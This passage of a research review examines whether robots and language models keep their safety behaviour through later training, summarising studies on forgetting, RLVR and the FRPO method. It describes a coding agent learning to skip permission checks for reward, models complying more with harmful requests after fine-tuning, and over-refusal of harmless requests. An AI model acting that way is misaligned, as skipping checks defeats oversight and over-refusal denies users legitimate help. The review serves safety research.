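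The agent trained using PPO with EWC never received the cost as part of its reward, so it learned to break the speed limit from the start. The EWC penalty then helped to preserve that behaviour, because a retention method keeps whatever the agent has learned, whether or not it is safe. The claim about EWC is sound, but it isn't evidence that the robot forgot how to be safe.

Cost-Fisher EWC is designed to avoid this by dividing each old sample's contribution to a parameter's importance by one plus the sample's cost. A step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, so it still counts half as much as a safe step. The method also leaves the reward unchanged, so the robot still earns more reward by speeding. The robot's costs were about as high as with ordinary EWC.

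Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They attribute the poor result to a weak penalty. But the reported reward, forgetting and cost are identical to those of plain PPO with EWC in every digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to the loss doesn't change its gradient. Subtracting the cost from the reward works because it changes how strongly training reinforces each action.

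### An arm that must not spill coffee

Speed limits make it hard to tell whether a robot is safe or incompetent, because a robot that has forgotten how to run will also stay under the limit. The third benchmark in the 2026 study avoids this problem. A simulated arm closes a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks, with a coffee mug between it and each goal. The benchmark measures safety by the mug's tilt in degrees.

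The cost under CPO jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. That jump may only mean that the arm had not yet learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. But the cost jumped again when the arm returned to the button after training on other tasks, which is better evidence that it had forgotten how to avoid the mug.

Safe EWC had no such jump, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and a success rate of 1 per cent. No method was both reliably safe and good at the tasks, and costs varied so much between runs and tasks that most differences between methods are uncertain.

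### Tests on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether EWC can preserve a policy that has already learned to respect a safety limit. They trained an arm in simulation to reach four targets without turning its joints too far, while varying the noise and the behaviour of the joints. The algorithm worked only on reducing the safety cost when it was above its limit, only on the reward when the cost was well below the limit, and on a combination of the two in between.

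They then adapted the policy to one target at a time, both on a real KUKA arm and in a realistic simulation of it. They compared four versions of this training, with and without the cost and with and without EWC:

- With the reward alone, the arm moved faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits.
- With the reward and EWC, the same thing happened.
- With the reward and the cost, the arm became safer on the current target but did worse on the others.
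- With all three, which the researchers call *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation*, the policy improved on the current target and kept most of its performance on the others. Only this version did better over all four targets than the policy from simulation.

EWC's failure without the cost is the clearest evidence here that retaining an old policy does not necessarily retain its safety. But the test was unusually harsh. The arm received a negative reward at every step, proportional to its distance from the target, and the episode ended if it hit a joint limit. Without the cost, hitting a limit could therefore raise the arm's total reward by ending the episode early. The researchers also used a single weight for the EWC penalty, and a larger one might have kept the arm closer to its safe behaviour.

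EWC can also slow the learning of safe behaviour. The policy trained in simulation already reached the joint limits for some targets, and for those targets the EWC penalty kept the policy close to the behaviour it needed to change.

In a second experiment, the arm had to grasp a small box without colliding with its stand. After adaptation with all three parts, the real arm's success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and it had no collisions in the final tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence about forgetting, because Josifovski and colleagues adapted the arm to only one box position, used five random seeds and did not test the versions without EWC or without the cost.

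### When retaining skill also retains safety

Retaining a skill also preserves safety when breaking the safety rule makes the task fail. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole ends the episode without reward, so an agent that still reaches the old goal must have avoided the holes. This doesn't guarantee that it would avoid them from states off its usual route.

When unsafe behaviour such as speeding earns more reward, retaining skill offers little protection. The engineer then needs to keep a penalty for unsafe behaviour in the objective during fine-tuning, or impose a limit that the reward cannot override. Even with the penalty, the agent can forget how to avoid hazards that are absent from the new task, so it also needs a retention method whose data include those hazards.

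Retained behaviour can also become unsafe when physical conditions change. An arm that learned to stop 10 centimetres from a hand with an empty gripper may overshoot when it carries a heavy load, even if its policy has not changed. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends testing an updated robot under both its previous and its current conditions, and checking old safety labels against its current sensors and movements. The survey shares two authors with *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation*.

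An alternative is to have a separate program override unsafe actions while the robot is running. The arm then stops for a hand even if its policy has forgotten to. But the program can hide the forgetting, so the survey recommends recording both the actions the policy proposed and those the robot carried out. If overrides become more frequent after an update, the policy has probably become less safe, and the robot now depends more on the program.

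## Do language models keep their safety behaviour through later training?

For a language model, the state is the conversation or task so far, including any tool results, and the action is the next token. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with serious crimes, then trains it further on mathematics problems. Hardly any of the new prompts resemble the requests it learned to refuse, but each update changes parameters that also produce its refusals.

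Later training therefore doesn't reach harmful requests, just as a robot arm that is still struggling with the handle doesn't reach the open drawer. But once the arm learns to open the drawer, it gets back to the cylinder and can relearn its grasp. Getting better at mathematics never leads a model to harmful requests, so ordinary training won't restore its refusals. The loss is easier to detect than a robot's lost grasp, though, because harmful requests are hard to reach only in training. A tester can type one before release, and a user can do so on the day of release.

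### Three causes of unsafe behaviour

After further training, a model may act unsafely because training on other prompts interfered with its safety behaviour. Only this cause counts as forgetting.

The reward may also favour unsafe behaviour. If a coding agent passes more tests by skipping a permission check, reinforcement learning will teach it to skip the check. A retention method would then have to counteract the reward.

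In other cases, the safety training never covered the situation. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in short chats may not have learned what to do when the fortieth step of a long task with tools turns out to be harmful. A model that never learned this behaviour can't forget it, and needs new safety training.

If the original model is also unsafe in the same situation, the safety training had a gap. Distinguishing interference from a bad reward is harder and requires checking whether unsafe answers earned more reward during training.

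### Harmless fine-tuning data

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Qi and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, can damage a model's safeguards.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how much safety behaviour two models lost when trained on three harmless tasks in sequence. The tasks were writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They trained the models on supplied answers, in all six possible orders. On average, Mistral-7B complied with 52.1 per cent of 240 harmful requests before the training and 68.7 per cent afterwards. For Llama-3-8B, the figure rose from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent. The training changed only LoRA adapters, so LoRA did not prevent the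 loss here, although it may have helped the robot models of Hu and colleagues. Training on code alone raised the rates by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

The training also reduced mistaken refusals. Before it, Llama refused 72.4 per cent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and afterwards it refused 12.3 per cent. It had become more willing to comply in general, which made it less safe but more useful for harmless requests like these.

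### Stock refusals

Models may lose refusals easily because they learn them as stock phrases. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. The most common opening among replies to harmless requests appeared in only about 1 per cent of them.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the gradients that different training targets produce. A fixed refusal gave a gradient of size 58.6 and an arbitrary fixed sentence 54.4, while answers written for each request gave 7.3. They conclude that a model learns a stock refusal as an isolated habit, which is easy to acquire and easy to overwrite. The gradients support the claim that the habit is easy to acquire, because they measure how strongly training pushes the model towards the refusal, but they don't measure how quickly later training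 removes it.

Their remedy is to train on natural answers that explain what is wrong with each request. Models trained this way were safer after further fine-tuning, but much of that advantage existed beforehand. Further fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's share of harmful responses from 24 to 87 per cent when its safety training used short refusals, and from 11 to 70 per cent when it used natural answers, a rise of about 60 points in both cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rise was slightly larger with natural answers (30 points against 26). In a third setup, it was smaller with natural answers (26 points against 38).

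### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code works. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that RLVR preserves safety. They tested models on 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets, before and after training. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

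The starting models differ in an important way that the average does not show. The changes below are in percentage points, calculated from the study's results for each set and weighted by the number of requests.

| Starting model | Further training | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | +4.0 |
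| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | +34.3 |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of the largest test set before this training and so had little safety to forget. Harmful answers increased slightly in all four other runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent on the largest set, a rise of about four times the standard error of the difference. RLVR still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model, although the supervised models were trained on different data. The results support, at most, the claim that RLVR does little harm to safety.

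*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides unusually clean evidence of interference. Models with 1 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after being trained by GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, even though nothing in the reward favoured compliance with such requests. The training included a KL penalty towards the earlier policy, but it applied only on the arithmetic prompts and did not prevent the drop in refusals.

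How much refusal behaviour the models lost depended on the text they were trained on at the end of pre-training. Lu and colleagues trained one copy on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and another on the same amount of text about safety, including critiques of harmful answers. After identical instruction training, the two copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. During the arithmetic training, the copy trained on safety text lost far fewer refusals.

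The same happened under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers. The web copy lost 32.2 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 24.0. The safety text had this effect only when it came last in pre-training, and the benefit almost disappeared when the text made up a much smaller fraction of the model's training history. Two models can therefore pass the same safety test and still differ in how much of their refusal behaviour they keep after further training.

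Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, report larger changes in behaviours other than refusal. They compared models trained to reason step by step with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On neutral prompts, the average toxicity score was 31.4 per cent for models trained with GRPO and 17.7 per cent for the ordinary models, and the shares of stereotyped answers were 14.4 and 4.9 per cent. The GRPO models also refused 15.8 per cent of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5 per cent for the ordinary models.

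Reinforcement learning may not have caused all of this. DeepScaleR, one of the GRPO models, started as a distilled model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Kini and colleagues found that, on neutral toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's KL divergence from the ordinary model was 346, close to the distilled model's 357, so most of the drift may date from the distillation. Their most dramatic result, a fall in a safety score from 80 to 20 per cent, also comes from distilled models.

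### When the reward favours unsafe answers

Cho and colleagues support their findings with a theorem about training with a KL penalty. Let $m$ be a way of answering prompt $x$, $g_x(m)$ its chance of earning the reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The best policy is then

$$p^*(m \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(m \mid x)\, e^{g_x(m)/\beta}}{\sum_{m'} p_{\text{ref}}(m' \mid x)\, e^{g_x(m')/\beta}}$$

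where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training. If success and safety are statistically independent, favouring successful answers leaves the average safety unchanged.

Later training can change safety behaviour substantially when that behaviour is not independent of task success. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission in 90 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 60 per cent of those. In the other 10 per cent, it skips the permission check and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy skips the check in 69 per cent of attempts. The penalty slows this change but does not remove the incentive to skip the check.

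The theorem does not rule out forgetting, because its formula treats each prompt separately and so leaves out interference.

The reward probably contributed to the loss of safety in an experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues. They trained models for safety, then used GRPO to make them more helpful, with a second model scoring the answers. The prompts included complex tasks that needed long answers. As the answers grew longer, the models also gave more detailed responses to harmful requests, and safety fell in every version. The researchers did not check whether harmful answers would have earned a higher score, so interference may also have contributed.

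### Using tools and working out harmful aims

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on harmless web-navigation tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's success rate by 20 per cent, but also made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Greater skill could explain part of this, because an agent that completes more tasks will complete more harmful ones even if it refuses just as often. But the model also became more willing to act, since training made it more likely to begin its response by acting instead of refusing.

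*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examines models trained by reinforcement learning to search for information. These models usually answered a harmful request by searching for something harmless. When a diagnostic condition bypassed this response, the safety of their searches was up to 68.6 per cent lower than that of the original models, a loss that ordinary tests could have missed. Adding a penalty on an internal signal associated with harmful searches restored the original safety without any harmful prompts in the training data.

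The content of the tool-use data matters too. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6 per cent of simulated tests before further training, and in 7.3 per cent after training on ToolACE, an existing set of tool-use examples. Training on examples designed to include bad conduct raised the rate to about 24 per cent, and filtering those examples made no meaningful difference. All of this training was supervised. The large increase is better described as learning bad conduct than as forgetting good conduct.

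Safety training can leave gaps in coverage even before any later training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were safe in every test where the harmful aim was stated in one place, but were less reliable when they had to piece it together from a long text. They also refused 41.2 and 36.4 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1.6 per cent before the safety training.

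### Safety examples or the old model's outputs

Developers can repair safety after the new training, but this may weaken the model's reasoning. According to *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason raised their harmfulness score by 43.7 per cent, and later safety training lowered the score but also reduced reasoning accuracy. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), however, reports that a small amount of training in reasoning about safety made models safer while preserving their reasoning ability.

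The alternative is to protect safety during the new training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of doing so, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + b\, L_{\text{examples}} + a\, L_{\text{match}}$$

Both used the same 500 stored prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, mixed with 5,000 examples of each new task. The term $L_{\text{examples}}$ trains the model on supplied refusals and helpful answers. The term $L_{\text{match}}$ penalises differences from the original model's logits, the scores it turns into token probabilities. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders.

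| Training | Mistral: complied with harmful requests | Mistral: refused harmless requests | Llama: complied with harmful requests | Llama: refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With safety examples | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the old logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

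Matching the old logits is a retention method, closely related to replay by behavioural cloning. It kept both models near their starting points, so Mistral still tended to help with harmful requests and Llama still made mistaken refusals. Training on the safety examples made Mistral refuse far more than it ever had, so their success came mostly from new learning rather than retention. Scores on the new tasks hardly differed between the methods and would not have revealed the extra refusals.

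Developers should therefore match the old model's outputs if they are satisfied with its behaviour, and use new examples if they are not. The mix of harmful and harmless stored prompts also affects what the model refuses. In two Mistral runs, making half the stored prompts harmless reduced mistaken refusals by 11 to 15 points, while compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

A KL penalty on the stored prompts would work much like logit matching but would weight the logit changes by token probability. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes under the old model's token probabilities, whereas the squared error in logit matching weights every token in the vocabulary equally. The KL penalty would therefore allow larger logit changes for tokens that the old model almost never uses.

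*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also supports matching stored outputs, which gave the best balance of safety and performance on the new task in a comparison with EWC, other continual learning methods and model merging. If the original safety data are unavailable, the model can generate a substitute. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models generate safety examples and mixed these into later training, which substantially reduced the loss of safety while only slightly reducing performance on the new task.

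### Preparing a model for later training

A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot make other people mix safety data into their training. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore change the earlier stage, in which the model first learns to be safe. Their method, *Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization* (FRPO), looks for a policy that would still earn a high safety reward after a limited amount of change:

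$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi)\right] \le \rho$$

$\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before safety training, and $Q$ is any policy within a KL distance $\rho$ that later training might produce. The reward $r$ measures how good $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$.

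Searching through every possible $Q$ would be impractical, but the worst one has a simple form: it multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Treating $\lambda$ as a setting that the developer chooses, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

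Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 on 90 per cent of its answers and 0 on the rest, while policy B always earns 0.85. Policy A scores higher under ordinary GRPO because its average reward is 0.9. Under FRPO with $\lambda = 0.2$, ignoring the KL penalty, policy A scores only 0.45 and policy B scores 0.85. Policy A scores lower because it already produces some bad answers, and a moderate change to the policy could make them much more common.

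FRPO needs only small changes to GRPO. The model samples eight answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average. Leaving aside a correction for the small sample, FRPO replaces $A_i$ in the update with

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right)$$

If one of the eight answers earns 0 and the others earn 1, GRPO gives the bad answer a weight of −0.88, and FRPO, with $\lambda = 0.2$, gives it −1.33. If four of the eight earn 0, GRPO gives each bad answer −0.50 and FRPO gives it −0.20. FRPO therefore concentrates on removing rare failures from prompts that the model usually handles well. As $\lambda$ grows, FRPO approaches GRPO. It requires no extra answers from the model.

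### How well FRPO works

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO, and then fine-tuned them on other data. After supervised training on Alpaca or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. With Mistral, FRPO also preserved more safety across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings. Safety still declined, and after the mathematics training, an earlier method that makes a model unlearn unsafe answers did better than FRPO.

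FRPO had little effect on ordinary performance. After the mathematics training, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on mathematics and the GRPO version 55.5, so FRPO's better safety did not result from learning less from the new data. The FRPO version scored 54.2 on general knowledge and 37.0 on following instructions, compared with 54.1 and 38.0 for the GRPO version, and both scored 24.4 on programming. When the later training rewarded helpfulness, however, models that kept more of their safety gained slightly less helpfulness.

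FRPO can protect other skills too. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models to about 73 per cent on a mathematics test, then fine-tuned them on code. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3 per cent on the mathematics test and the best FRPO model, with $\lambda = 2$, scored 64.5 per cent. Both scored about 62 per cent on programming. FRPO did better than GRPO at every value of $\lambda$ tested, but the margin varied, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the FRPO model scored 53.6 per cent in mathematics.

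The researchers suggest a formula for choosing $\lambda$ from the spread of the rewards and the expected drift. The value it gives matches their best setting for safety, but this may be partly luck, because the derivation limits the KL divergence between whole answers and they insert a per-token value, which is far smaller for a long answer.

FRPO also assumes that later training will not change the model too much on the safety prompts, where it may change more than on the new task's prompts. The experiments suggest that this assumption often holds well enough for FRPO to help. However, the mathematics training after the safety stage was supervised, so the experiments did not test whether FRPO would prevent the smaller losses seen after RLVR.
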